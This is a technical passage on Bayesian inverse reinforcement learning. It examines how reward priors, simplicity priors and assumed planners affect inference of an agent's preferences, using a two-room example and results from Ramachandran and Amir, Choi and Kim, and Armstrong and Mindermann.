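The posterior rarely has a simple formula, so programs draw samples from it. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk over a grid of reward functions. At each step it proposes a neighbouring reward and compares the two posterior densities. It always moves if the neighbour's density is higher, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the neighbour's density to the current one. In the long run, the walk visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. Finding Q* for every proposal takes the most computation, so PolicyWalk keeps the current optimal policy until a new reward makes some other action better.

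ValueWalk, the 2024 method of Bajgar and colleagues, reverses the calculation by proposing action-values and computing the reward from them, which takes a single application of the Bellman equation. A newer method, QVIRL, fits a Gaussian distribution to the action-values instead of sampling them. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) reports that QVIRL can learn two Atari games from raw pixels. These methods make priors practical in larger problems, but the observer still has to supply the prior.

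### Five priors and the reasons for them

When nothing else is known about the rewards, Ramachandran and Amir use the principle of maximum entropy to justify treating those of different states as independent draws from one distribution. Four of their five priors have this form.

| Prior | Their reason for using it | Where its density is highest in the two rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −Rmax to Rmax | The observer knows only the range | Nowhere in particular |
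| Gaussian | Most states have negligible rewards | (0, 0) |
| Laplacian | Most states have negligible rewards | (0, 0) |
| Beta | A few goal states have high rewards and the rest low ones | (0, 0), (0, Rmax), (Rmax, 0) and (Rmax, Rmax) |
| Ising | Neighbouring states have similar rewards | Where x and y have the same sign |

They also suggest an improper uniform prior, P(R) = 1 for every reward, for an observer who doesn't want to set Rmax. In the two rooms, this prior doesn't give a usable posterior. Adding a constant to both rewards leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the likelihood's total over all rewards is infinite and the posterior probabilities cannot sum to one.

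The Gaussian and Laplacian priors share a justification, but the Laplacian suits it better. If both have a variance of 1, the Gaussian puts 8% of rewards within 0.1 of zero and 0.3% more than 3 from zero. The Laplacian puts 13% and 1.4% in those ranges, so it has more negligible rewards and more large ones.

The Beta prior has the density

P(r) ∝ 1 / √((r/Rmax)(1 − r/Rmax)),

which is high near zero and near Rmax and low in between. But it is symmetric, so it makes high rewards as common as low ones, whereas a planning problem with a few goals would need a lopsided version. It also excludes negative rewards. Two of its four peaks in the two-room example are constant rewards.

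The Ising prior comes from a model of magnetism. Its density is proportional to

exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s)),

where the first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states. With this sign convention, J must be negative for neighbours to have similar rewards. If each room's reward can only be −1 or 1, with J = −1 and H = 0, the two rooms pay the same with probability 0.88. A prior that favours smooth rewards thus favours constant ones most of all.

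Ramachandran and Amir compared the Ising prior with the uniform and Gaussian priors on adventure games in which an agent explores a dungeon, collecting treasure and avoiding guards and traps. Each state is described by a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has the key, and neighbouring states differ in one fact. Neighbouring states often have similar rewards because many facts are irrelevant at any given moment. For example, once the agent has the treasure, it no longer matters whether the door is locked. For games of 10 to 1,000 states, the Ising prior gave rewards significantly closer to the true ones than the other two priors did. This shows that a prior helps when it describes the environment well. But they measured only the distance between the inferred and true rewards, did not test the Laplacian or Beta priors, and chose games that suited the Ising prior.

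A Gaussian process extends the idea of similar neighbours to features with continuous values. It makes the rewards of any set of states jointly Gaussian, with correlations that depend on how similar the states' features are. The method of Levine, Popović and Koltun in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011) also learns from the demonstrations how much each feature counts towards similarity. On grids of coloured objects, where the true reward depended on a combination of distances, their method did as well as the true reward with 16 demonstrations, even on new grids. It beat a maximum-entropy method with a Laplacian prior, though Levine and colleagues say they chose tasks that are hard for rewards built as weighted sums. The review *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025) still presents the Gaussian process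 as the standard form of Bayesian IRL.

Learning the prior from the same data can bring the constant reward back. Levine and colleagues found that their objective can grow without limit as the rewards and their prior variance both shrink to zero. In the two-room example, if x and y have independent Gaussian priors with variance v, the prior density at (0, 0) is 1/(2πv), which is 0.16 for v = 1 and about 1,600 for v = 0.0001. The likelihood of nine Rights in ten is 0.00098 at (0, 0) and at most 0.039 for any rewards. A program that chooses both v and the rewards to maximize the product of density and likelihood can therefore always increase the product by moving them closer to zero. Levine and colleagues prevent this with a further prior on the variance and the feature weights, which penalizes settings that tie the rewards of different states too closely.

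### Flat over rewards, uneven over behaviour

The uniform prior, which seems the natural choice for an observer with no information, can make some policies more probable than others, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) prove in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. If x and y are uniform between −1 and 1, "always go Right" and "always go Left" are each optimal with probability one half, while staying put and switching rooms have probability zero.

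Letting the reward depend on the action as well as the room doesn't remove the unevenness. With four independent uniform rewards, one for each room and action, the probabilities are 34% each for always going Right and always going Left, 29% for switching every time and only 3% for staying put. Staying is rare because it requires the rewards for staying in the two rooms to be nearly equal. Otherwise the agent would gain by moving once to the better room and staying there.

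The conversion formula in ValueWalk shows the same effect. A uniform density over rewards becomes a density over action-values proportional to the determinant of I − γP, where P is the transition matrix under the optimal policy. In the two rooms, this determinant is 0.19 for switching, 0.1 for always going Right and 0.01 for staying. But Bajgar and colleagues report that omitting the determinant made no significant difference to their samples, so the unevenness may not matter much in practice.

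Lazzati and Metelli replace the uniform prior with one that gives every deterministic policy the same probability. The new prior is uniform over rewards whose optimal values and losses from choosing a worse action stay within certain limits. These limits depend on the environment, so a prior that gives policies equal probability in one environment may not do so in another. They then average all the rewards that fit the observed policy. If the agent is optimal, the average (after rescaling) is the indicator reward, which gives 1 for whatever the agent did. If the agent is soft-optimal, the average is log π(a | s). Under Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood, it is the logarithm of the ratio of the action's probability to that of the most probable action. For an agent that presses R 90% of the time, this reward is 0 for R and −2.20 for L, so pressing R is still the best action when the wires are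 swapped.

So an observer who averages under this prior recovers only a copy of the policy. In one simulation, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the arrow keys in a grid after the demonstration, and the resulting agent tried to replay the recorded key presses. They present their priors as a mathematical device for choosing among policies, not as a belief about where rewards come from.

A prior on β can be uneven too. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis treat β as unknown and give it an exponential prior with a mean of 1, and they give each state's average reward a uniform prior between 0 and 1. In the two rooms, these priors imply a probability of 0.41 that the agent goes Right between 47.5% and 52.5% of the time, even though neither prior seems to assume that agents are indifferent. This happens because either a small β or a small difference in rewards is enough to make the agent's choices nearly random.

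In experiments on random environments and mazes, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis found that policies based on their main method outperformed the demonstrator, while those based on PolicyWalk's posterior did not. They attribute PolicyWalk's results to its "very restrictive prior". The comparison doesn't isolate the prior, though, because their implementation of PolicyWalk also leaves out the denominator of the likelihood.

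Recent applications mostly take the prior as given. For example, *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still assumes independent rewards. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) first infers a posterior over policies and derives the rewards from it.

The QVIRL experiments show how much can depend on the prior when the agent leaves most states unvisited. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues generated 100 grids of 64 states with Gaussian rewards and recorded five demonstrations of five moves in each, which covered at most 25 states. They scored policies on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the best possible under the true reward. Averaged over ValueWalk's posterior, the truly optimal policy scored only 64, while the policy ValueWalk learned scored 112. The posterior still allowed negative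 rewards in unvisited states, and the optimal policy did nothing to avoid them.

### Zero probability at the peak

Under any continuous prior on x and y, the probability that they are exactly equal is zero. Bayes' theorem multiplies this prior probability by the likelihood, so the posterior probability is also zero whatever the agent does. An observer with such a prior remains certain that the agent has a preference even after watching it choose by tossing a fair coin a million times.

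Yet the Gaussian and Laplacian priors have their highest density at (0, 0), which is a constant reward. That point still has zero probability, because a density is a probability per unit of area and a single point has no area. To get a nonzero probability, the observer must consider a region around the point, such as all rewards for which x and y differ by less than 0.1. The Gaussian prior with a variance of 1 gives this region a probability of 5.6%, and the uniform prior between −1 and 1 gives it 9.8%. So near-constant rewards can have a sizeable probability even though exactly constant ones have none.

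That probability depends on how many states the observer distinguishes. With ten rooms and the same uniform prior, the chance that all ten rewards lie within 0.1 of one another is about 2 in 100 billion, because near-constant rewards make up a much smaller share of a ten-dimensional space than of a two-dimensional one. The observer has no more reason to expect preferences in a building with ten rooms than in one with two.

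Brown and Niekum normalize the reward by requiring the absolute values of its weights to sum to 1, but they point out that this rules out only the all-zero reward.

A continuous prior can therefore help to estimate how strong a preference is, but it cannot be used to test whether there is one. That test requires giving the constant reward itself a positive prior probability.

### Testing for a preference

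Let g be β times the gap in action-values, so that the agent goes Right with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−g)). The observer compares "no preference", under which g is exactly zero, with "some preference", under which g is uniform between −G and G. The observer gives each hypothesis a prior probability, perhaps one half. The Bayes factor for a preference is the probability of the recording under "some preference" divided by its probability under "no preference". A factor above 1 is evidence for a preference, and a factor below 1 is evidence against it.

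Suppose the agent goes Right nine times and Left once. The probability of the recording under "no preference" is 1/1024. Under "some preference" we average p⁹(1 − p) over the possible values of g:

(1/2G) ∫ p⁹(1 − p) dg, with g running from −G to G.

Because dp = p(1 − p) dg, the integral is equal to ∫ p⁸ dp, which is close to 1/9 when G is large. The Bayes factor is then approximately 1024/(18G), or 57/G. Here are the exact values, with the corresponding results for other recordings:

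| Choices of Right out of ten | G = 5 | G = 10 | G = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 229 | 367 | 498 |
| 9 | 10.7 | 5.7 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.081 | 0.0081 |

When the agent chooses Right nine times in ten, the conclusion depends on G. If the two hypotheses start out equally probable, the probability that the agent has no preference is 9% with G = 5, 15% with G = 10 and 64% with G = 100. An observer who made G very large to be neutral would conclude that the agent is probably indifferent. Statisticians call this the Jeffreys–Lindley effect.

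The wide prior favors agents that are almost perfectly consistent, so it is not neutral. An agent takes both actions at least 1% of the time only if g is between −4.6 and 4.6. That range covers 92% of the prior when G = 5 but less than 5% when G = 100. Most agents under the wide prior are very unlikely to produce even one Left among nine Rights, so a coin explains that recording better. If the agent goes Right all ten times, widening the prior has the opposite effect. Half of the possible agents nearly always go Right under a wide prior, so the Bayes factor against the coin approaches 1024/2 = 512.

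More data reduce the problem when the preference is clear. Ninety Rights in a hundred give a Bayes factor of about 4 × 10¹³ even at G = 100. When the preference is faint, the prior's width still matters. Sixty Rights in a hundred give a Bayes factor of 1.9 at G = 1, 0.38 at G = 5 and 0.02 at G = 100.

Putting the uniform prior on p instead of on g, with p between 0 and 1, avoids the choice of G and gives a Bayes factor of 9.3 for nine Rights in ten. But this prior also makes an assumption, that an agent is as likely to go Right between 50% and 60% of the time as between 90% and 100%. It would be better to base the prior on how consistently similar agents act on preferences the observer already knows.

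In Bayesian IRL, the observer sets the width of the prior on g indirectly, through Rmax and β, so it is easy to overlook. With rewards between −Rmax and Rmax, g cannot exceed 1.8βRmax in the two rooms. If β and Rmax are both 1, no agent goes Right more than 86% of the time. With β fixed, Rmax therefore limits how consistent agents can be and is more than a choice of units. Ramachandran and Amir prove that PolicyWalk converges quickly under a uniform prior if Rmax shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of states. They say this isn't a real restriction, because the observer can scale the rewards back up afterwards without changing the optimal policy. Rescaling does preserve the optimal policy, but a smaller Rmax changes the posterior unless β grows to compensate. With Rmax = 1/2 and β = 1, the agent cannot go Right more than 71% of the time.

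### Penalties as priors

The reward with the highest posterior density is the MAP estimate (from "maximum a posteriori"). Taking logarithms in Bayes' theorem shows that it maximizes

log P(D | R) + log P(R).

The l2 and l1 penalties correspond to Gaussian and Laplacian priors, because the logarithm of a Gaussian prior is a constant minus a multiple of the sum of squares, and the logarithm of a Laplacian prior is a constant minus a multiple of the sum of absolute values. A heavier penalty corresponds to a narrower prior.

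Ramachandran and Amir state a stronger result, that Ng and Russell's linear program gives the MAP estimate under a Laplacian prior when the agent's policy is optimal and fully known. They omit the proof, and the result doesn't hold if we take their posterior as printed. With one observation in each room and β = 1, the logarithm of that posterior for y ≥ x is, up to a constant,

x + 19y − λ(|x| + |y|),

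where λ is larger for a narrower prior. The maximum is the constant reward (Rmax, Rmax) for λ below 1, (0, Rmax) for λ between 1 and 19, and (0, 0) above that. The linear program gives (−Rmax, Rmax) for λ below 2 and (0, 0) above it. Restoring the denominator doesn't make them agree, since the log-likelihood then levels off as the gap grows, while the program's margin term keeps rising in proportion. To get the linear program exactly, we need a likelihood proportional to the exponential of the margin, with rewards that make the observed policy suboptimal ruled out.

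Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), allow this kind of freedom. They let the likelihood be proportional to exp(βf), where f can be any measure of how well a reward fits the behaviour. Several earlier methods then become MAP estimates:

| Method | What f measures | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's method for recorded trajectories | The demonstrator's total reward minus the best achievable total | Uniform |
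| Maximum margin planning without its loss function | The same difference, or its square | Gaussian |
| Syed and Schapire's game-theoretic method | The learned policy's smallest advantage over the demonstrator on any feature | Uniform |
| Neu and Szepesvári's policy matching | How closely predicted action probabilities match observed ones | Uniform |
| Maximum entropy | The log-probability of the recorded paths | Uniform |

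The table makes each method's assumptions easier to see and lets an observer combine one method's measure of fit with another's prior. It doesn't show that the assumptions are true. Almost any objective made of a fit term and a penalty can be rewritten this way, whether or not anyone believes that agents make mistakes with those probabilities or that rewards follow that distribution.

The translation also does not exclude the constant reward. Under the zero reward, the demonstrator's total and the best achievable total are both zero, so f in the first two rows reaches its highest possible value. With a uniform prior, the zero reward is therefore one of the MAP estimates, and with a Gaussian prior it is the only one for every agent. Maximum margin planning normally avoids this through its loss function, which the version in the table leaves out.

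A MAP estimate also depends on which variable the observer uses to express beliefs. Suppose the observer who saw nine Rights in ten started with a uniform prior over p. The posterior density of p peaks at 0.9, which corresponds to g = 2.20. If the observer expresses the same beliefs as a density over g, the peak moves to g = 1.61, or p = 0.83. The two densities give the same probability to every range of behaviour, but their peaks differ because the conversion from p to g stretches some parts of the scale more than others. A MAP estimate of zero therefore means only that the density peaks there on the observer's chosen scale, not that the zero reward is probable.

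### The peak and the average

Ramachandran and Amir recommend the posterior mean over the MAP estimate. The mean minimizes the expected squared error, and they prove that a policy optimal for the mean reward also has the smallest expected loss over the posterior. Choi and Kim argue for the MAP estimate, because the mean averages in many rewards inconsistent with the behaviour.

Their example is a chain of five states. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, while the other always returns to the leftmost state. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first action is optimal in every state. The observer sees the optimal action in every state, knows the three middle rewards, and has to infer the other two, both between 0 and 1. With Gaussian priors centred on the true values, returning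 is the better action in the leftmost state under the posterior mean, and with a uniform prior it is better in the two leftmost states. The MAP estimate gives the correct policy with either prior.

The Gaussian version of this example is weaker evidence against the posterior mean than it appears. Choi and Kim say that the prior mean equals the true reward, but truncating the distributions at 0 and 1 moves their means far from it. The Gaussians have a variance of 1, so they are almost flat over that range, and the prior means are about 0.47 for the left end and 0.54 for the right. If an agent that would step off the chain stays where it is, moving right from the left end is best only when the left reward is less than about 0.26 times the right one, and the prior means don't meet this condition. The peak of the prior stays at the true reward, which gives the MAP estimate an advantage. The example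 still shows that a posterior mean can recommend an action that contradicts every observation in that state.

Choi and Kim also compared priors on grids divided into regions with one reward weight each. They drew the true weights from a Gaussian distribution and gave the methods ten recordings of 50 steps. The table shows results for their MAP method using Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood, with a uniform prior and with the Gaussian used to draw the true weights. Reward error is the distance between the true and learned weights, and policy loss is the value lost by acting on the learned weights.

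| Grid | Weights | Reward error, uniform | Reward error, Gaussian | Policy loss, uniform | Policy loss, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24 | 36 | 4.45 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 24 × 24 | 144 | 8.46 | 1.30 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 24 × 24 | 576 | 13.87 | 2.40 | 1.06 | 0.40 |
| 32 × 32 | 64 | 5.68 | 0.94 | 1.63 | 0.41 |
| 32 × 32 | 256 | 10.50 | 1.62 | 1.34 | 0.77 |
| 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 18.21 | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.87 |

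With 36 weights, changing the prior cut the reward error by more than four fifths and hardly affected the policy loss. The recordings were enough to determine good behaviour, but the observer's conclusions about the rewards depended mostly on the prior. In the other grids, the correct prior also reduced the policy loss, by more than half in three of them, presumably because the recordings left more of the relevant weights undetermined.

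Reward error depends partly on the size of the estimated weights, and estimates with small weights do well on it. Choi and Kim give the variance of the true weights as 0.1. With that variance, the zero reward would have an error of about 1.9 with 36 weights, less than half the error of the uniform prior's estimate. If 0.1 was instead the standard deviation, the zero reward would have an error of about 2.4 with 576 weights and 3.2 with 1,024, almost exactly the errors in the Gaussian column. The pattern suggests that 0.1 was the standard deviation, in which case the Gaussian prior did well in the largest problems mainly by keeping the weights small.

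On the same grids with 36 weights, replacing the uniform prior with the correct Gaussian lowered the posterior mean's reward error from 3.27 to 0.86 but raised its policy loss from 1.38 to 2.21. With 144 weights, the change lowered both.

In a simulated car race, Choi and Kim used a prior centred on 1 for the goal's weight and on 0 for all other weights. One driver's true weights were 1 for reaching the goal, 0.1 for high speed and 0 for everything else. The MAP estimate was 1.00 for the goal and 0.29 for high speed, and the posterior mean was 0.96 and 0.32. The driver finished in 20 steps, compared with 25 under the MAP reward and 33 under the mean, because both learned drivers spent longer on the track at high speed. Both estimates also gave leaving the track a weight of about −0.2, although the driver was indifferent to it. The driver had rarely left the track, and a continuous prior gave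 no probability to a weight of exactly zero.

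## Simplicity priors and how the constant reward returns

An observer who gives the constant reward a positive prior probability has to decide how large that probability should be. One way to decide is by simplicity. The observer chooses a language for writing down reward functions and gives each reward R a prior probability proportional to

2^(−L(R)),

where L(R) is its description length, the number of bits in its shortest description. Every additional bit halves the probability. (The probabilities have a finite sum as long as no description is the beginning of another.) This is a formal version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits.

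### Long copies and a short constant

Suppose an agent in a maze of 1,000 rooms, each with four doors, always takes the shortest route to room 617. Naming a room takes about 10 bits, so a reward of 1 for reaching room 617 has a short description. The indicator reward, which rewards the agent for whatever it does, has to specify a door in every room. A plain list of doors takes 2 bits per room, or 2,000 bits. The log-policy reward, its counterpart for noisy agents, is no shorter. A simplicity prior therefore makes the goal far more probable than a reward that copies the behaviour, whereas a penalty on the size of the reward could favour the copy.

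But the prior only penalizes copies of complicated behaviour. In the two rooms, "going Right gives 1" is about as short as "Right gives 1", and "everything gives 0" is at least as short as either. If the observer checks only whether a reward makes the behaviour optimal, the zero reward passes for every agent, and in most languages no other reward that passes is shorter. A goal can only be preferred to the zero reward if it predicts the behaviour better, so the observer again needs a model of how an agent with a given reward behaves.

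### Counting the bits

Recordings also have a length. An efficient code needs −log₂ P bits for a recording that has probability P. Under a simplicity prior, the MAP estimate is therefore the reward that minimizes

L(R) − log₂ P(D | R),

the bits needed to describe the reward plus the bits needed to describe the recording D once the reward is known.

Under the constant reward, a soft-optimal agent in the two rooms is equally likely to choose Left or Right, so each choice takes 1 bit to encode and ten choices take 10 bits. Under the best fit to nine Rights in ten, each Right takes 0.15 bits and the one Left takes 3.32, for a total of 4.7 bits. A goal is therefore preferred to the constant reward only if its description is less than 5.3 bits longer. With 100 choices in the same proportion, the limit is 53 bits.

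| Recording | Bits under the constant reward | Bits under the best fit | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Rights in 10 | 10 | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| 9 Rights in 10 | 10 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| 60 Rights in 100 | 100 | 97.1 | 2.9 |
| 90 Rights in 100 | 100 | 46.9 | 53.1 |

The number of bits needed to describe a goal depends on the language. In one small language, the first bit indicates whether the two rooms give different rewards. If they do, a second bit identifies the better room and two more bits specify one of four differences in reward: 0.45, 1.22, 2.44 or 5.11. With these differences, the agent chooses the better room 60%, 75%, 90% or 99% of the time, respectively. The constant reward takes 1 bit, so its prior probability is one half. The eight other reward functions take 4 bits each, so each has a prior probability of one sixteenth.

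In this language, a reward with a goal takes 3 more bits to describe than the constant reward. When the agent goes Right nine times in ten, a goal shortens the description of its choices by more than 3 bits, so the most probable reward favours Right by 2.44 and the probability of the constant reward falls to 10%. The saving is too small for seven Rights in ten, and just too small for sixty in a hundred. An agent that makes ten choices by tossing a fair coin will appear to have a goal only if it goes to the same room at least nine times, which happens 2% of the time. Without the simplicity prior, accepting the best fit produced a false preference in 75% of cases.

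The constant reward would also keep its probability of one half in a larger building if the first bit meant the same thing there. Under a uniform prior, by contrast, even near-constant rewards were extremely improbable in a larger building.

### What the invariance theorem guarantees

The observer need not give the constant reward the shortest description. Suppose the observer swaps two descriptions, so that a difference of 2.44 in favour of Right takes 1 bit and the constant reward takes 4. After seven Rights in ten, the total is 12 bits for that difference and 14 for the constant reward, so the agent now appears to prefer Right. In the original language, the constant reward had the lower total for the same recording.

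The invariance theorem limits this dependence for universal languages, in which any computer program can be written. If x and y are two such languages, some program in x can run any description written in y. An object's shortest description in x is therefore longer than its shortest description in y by at most the length of that program. The same holds in the other direction, so the two lengths differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the object.

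This guarantee is useful when two rewards predict different behaviour. If each translator takes 1,000 bits, changing the language can add up to 2,000 bits to a goal's disadvantage against the constant reward. An agent that goes Right 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits of evidence per choice, so about 3,800 choices make up for it. But the theorem does not guarantee that the constant is small. Goertzel (2020) argues in *Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity* that it therefore gives little practical help to a reasoner with limited resources. He adds that choosing the simplest language doesn't solve the problem, because that choice also requires a measure of simplicity.

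The theorem does not help when two rewards predict the same behaviour, because then no amount of data can outweigh the difference in length. The rewards (0, 1) and (−1, 0) are an example. In a language that marks negative numbers with a minus sign, (0, 1) is shorter, so we infer that the agent likes Right. In a language that records costs instead of rewards, (−1, 0) is shorter, so we infer that the agent dislikes Left.

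### Unknown planners

Under the constant reward, encoding ten choices took 10 bits only because the observer assumed that an agent without preferences chooses by tossing a fair coin. If the observer has to infer how the agent chooses as well as what it wants, the agent may instead have a fixed habit of going Right 90% of the time, regardless of the rewards in the rooms. Combined with the zero reward, this habit predicts the recording exactly as well as the fitted goal does, and the choices take 4.7 bits to encode in either case.

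Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) analyse this problem in general in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They are concerned with people, whose mistakes are often systematic rather than random. They describe an agent by a planner p and a reward R. The planner is a function that takes any reward and returns a policy, so it contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. To rule out any shortage of data, they assume that the observer knows the environment and the agent's complete policy. They also assume that policies are deterministic and that rewards lie between −1 and 1.

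For the agent that always goes Right, compatible pairs include the following:

| Planner | Reward | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes total reward | Being in Right pays 1 | It wants to be in Right and succeeds |
| Minimizes total reward | Being in Right pays −1 | It wants to avoid Right and always fails |
| Goes Right whatever the reward | Everything pays 0 | It wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Going Right pays 1 | It wants to do what it does |
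| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Going Right pays −1 | It wants to do anything else |

Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, since a planner that returns the policy π for every reward satisfies the theorem. The behaviour therefore excludes no rewards when the planner is unrestricted, whereas it excluded (1, 0) as a reward for the rooms when the observer assumed an optimal agent.

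Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with a result of Everitt and colleagues (2017) about regret, the difference between the best achievable total reward and the total a policy earns. For any policy a machine follows on the agent's behalf, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and reward. In the two-room example, suppose the machine starts in Left and moves for the agent, and one room gives a reward of 1 and the other −1. A machine that always picks the room with reward −1 loses 2 at every step after the start, for a total regret of 18 with γ = 0.9. By tossing a coin, the machine can limit its expected regret to 9, and no policy guarantees less.

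These are no-free-lunch results, which show that no method of inference works without assumptions. They are hardly surprising, since the planner could be any function. NeurIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, published its referees' reports. One referee considered this part a small step from Everitt and colleagues' theorem and thought the new contribution was the argument about simplicity.

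A related result covers people's answers when they compare two options. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of choosing option i over option j as

βᵢⱼ(vᵢ − vⱼ) + ηᵢⱼ,

where v is the reward, β the attention that the person pays to it, and η a default tendency to pick one option. For any rewards and any amounts of attention, some set of defaults fits the data perfectly. If every option has the same reward, the defaults do all the work. The paper concludes that neither more answers nor a prior over rewards can resolve this alone.

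### Simplicity and the degenerate pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this no-free-lunch result still holds if we assume that simple explanations are more probable, an assumption that is usually enough to overcome such results. They measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. They consider the last three pairs in the table above, which they call degenerate. In general form, these are an indifferent planner with the zero reward, a greedy planner with the indicator reward, and the negation of the greedy pair.

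Their argument starts with the simplest compatible pair. A short instruction applies its planner to its reward, which produces the policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For example, a program can wrap the policy in a planner that ignores its input, then pair that planner with a zero reward. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair.

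The word "slightly" depends on the language, so they call a language c-reasonable if these operations add no more than c bits to any pair. They then prove two propositions for such languages:

- The three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest compatible pair.
- For any compatible pair (p, R), the negated pair (−p, −R) is compatible and within c bits of it. Here −p is the planner that does with R what p would do with −R.

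They acknowledge that the conclusion is false for some languages. For instance, a language could describe the true pair by the single symbol 0 and give every other pair a very long description.

Counting running time as well as length makes little difference. The indifferent planner ignores the reward, so it runs about as fast as the policy. The greedy planner has to run the policy once for each action it compares, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that it can avoid this if it has access to the program that computes the reward. Restricting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help either, because the zero reward is as simple as a reward can be and the greedy planner is about as simple as a planner can be. Requiring the planner and reward to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures that are indifferent in some states and greedy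 in others.

### Is the sensible explanation the shortest?

A pair within c bits of the simplest pair can still have a much lower prior probability, because 20 bits correspond to a factor of about a million. In the maze, suppose that a general route-planning program takes 500 bits, the goal takes 10, and wrapping a policy takes 20. The planner and the goal together take 510 bits. The shortest program for the policy is probably the same planner applied to the same goal, so the indifferent planner with the zero reward takes 530 bits. The first proposition holds with c = 20, but the sensible pair is about a million times more probable under a simplicity prior.

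The result is different for simpler behaviour. Listing the agent's doors takes fewer bits than the planner and its goal if the maze has fewer than about 240 rooms, even with the wrapping included. In the two rooms, the list takes only 2 bits, so the indifferent planner and the zero reward need 22 bits and the sensible pair needs about 500. The constant reward wins easily, although the agent may be running the same route planner as in the maze. (Universal priors over agents and devices turn this kind of comparison into a test for goals.)

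To show that simplicity favours degenerate explanations of people, Armstrong and Mindermann must therefore also claim that any pair we would consider reasonable is much more complex than the simplest one. They conjecture this and give three mostly qualitative arguments for it.

- A reasonable pair has to specify how large each bias is in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to include such details.
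- Judgements about rationality contain information that isn't in the behaviour. They vary between cultures and between people, and the same person may change their mind after hearing an argument.
- People have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method for separating preferences from mistakes.

Critics in online discussions of the paper have pointed out that a reasonable pair can be extremely complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, as the planner and goal were in the maze, so none of this settles the matter. They also argue that the same reasoning would count against using simplicity in physics, because an empty initial state with a law that lists everything that ever happens is only slightly longer than the shortest combination of laws and initial conditions, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding laws.

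The reply is that a reasonable planner-reward pair determines both the behaviour and which parts of it are mistakes. The shortest program that outputs both must be longer than the shortest program for the behaviour alone, unless a short calculation can identify the mistakes from the behaviour, and nobody has found one. This is a good reason to doubt that identifying the mistakes takes few extra bits, but it isn't a proof. The shortest program for human behaviour might itself consist of a planner acting on a reward, in which case few extra bits would be needed. A NeurIPS referee similarly complained that the submitted version of the paper assumed without justification that the biases are complex even when the behaviour is known, but later found the authors' explanation convincing.

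The conjecture remains open, and the answer probably depends on the agent. If a program was built from a planner and a goal, its shortest description may well be a sensible pair. But a brain may not divide into those parts. In that case, many different divisions could have descriptions of similar length, and there would be no particular reason to think the shortest was right.

The negated pair is a more serious problem, because it doesn't depend on the conjecture. In the maze, "minimize" takes about as many bits as "maximize", and "room 617 pays −1" takes about one more bit than "room 617 pays 1". A simplicity prior is therefore nearly neutral between an agent that wants to reach room 617 and one that wants to avoid it but always chooses the worst action for that goal. Physicists can ignore double negations in their theories because the predictions are the same, but a machine that accepted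 the second explanation and tried to help by maximizing the inferred reward would keep the agent out of room 617.

### Fixing the planner in advance

The most common reply is to assume a planner, as all the methods in the previous sections did. This removes the premise of the first theorem. For example, if we know that the agent is soft-optimal with a given β, the zero reward again predicts uniformly random choices, and the negated pair is ruled out. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that economists often assume a known discount factor as well.

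But how much we can infer depends on what we assume about the agent's behavior. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies agents that are still learning to act well. If we assume only that such an agent's average regret approaches zero over time, we can generally infer no more than its preferred action in each state. If we assume Boltzmann rationality, the action-based noise model that Ramachandran and Amir used, we can also bound the error in the inferred reward.

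Assuming the wrong planner can also lead to inferring the wrong reward. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. If we assume that people care too much about the short term, we might infer that the student loves writing late at night. We would infer that the student wanted to finish on time if our model included the tendency to underestimate how long work takes.

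### Learning the planner from known goals

Shah and colleagues tested whether an observer could learn the planner instead of assuming it. They simulated agents on 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarding or punishing squares. One agent was optimal and five had biases: two kinds of inconsistent discounting, short-sightedness, overconfidence and underconfidence. Each of the six also had a noisy version. The learned planner was a neural network whose structure resembles a standard planning algorithm.

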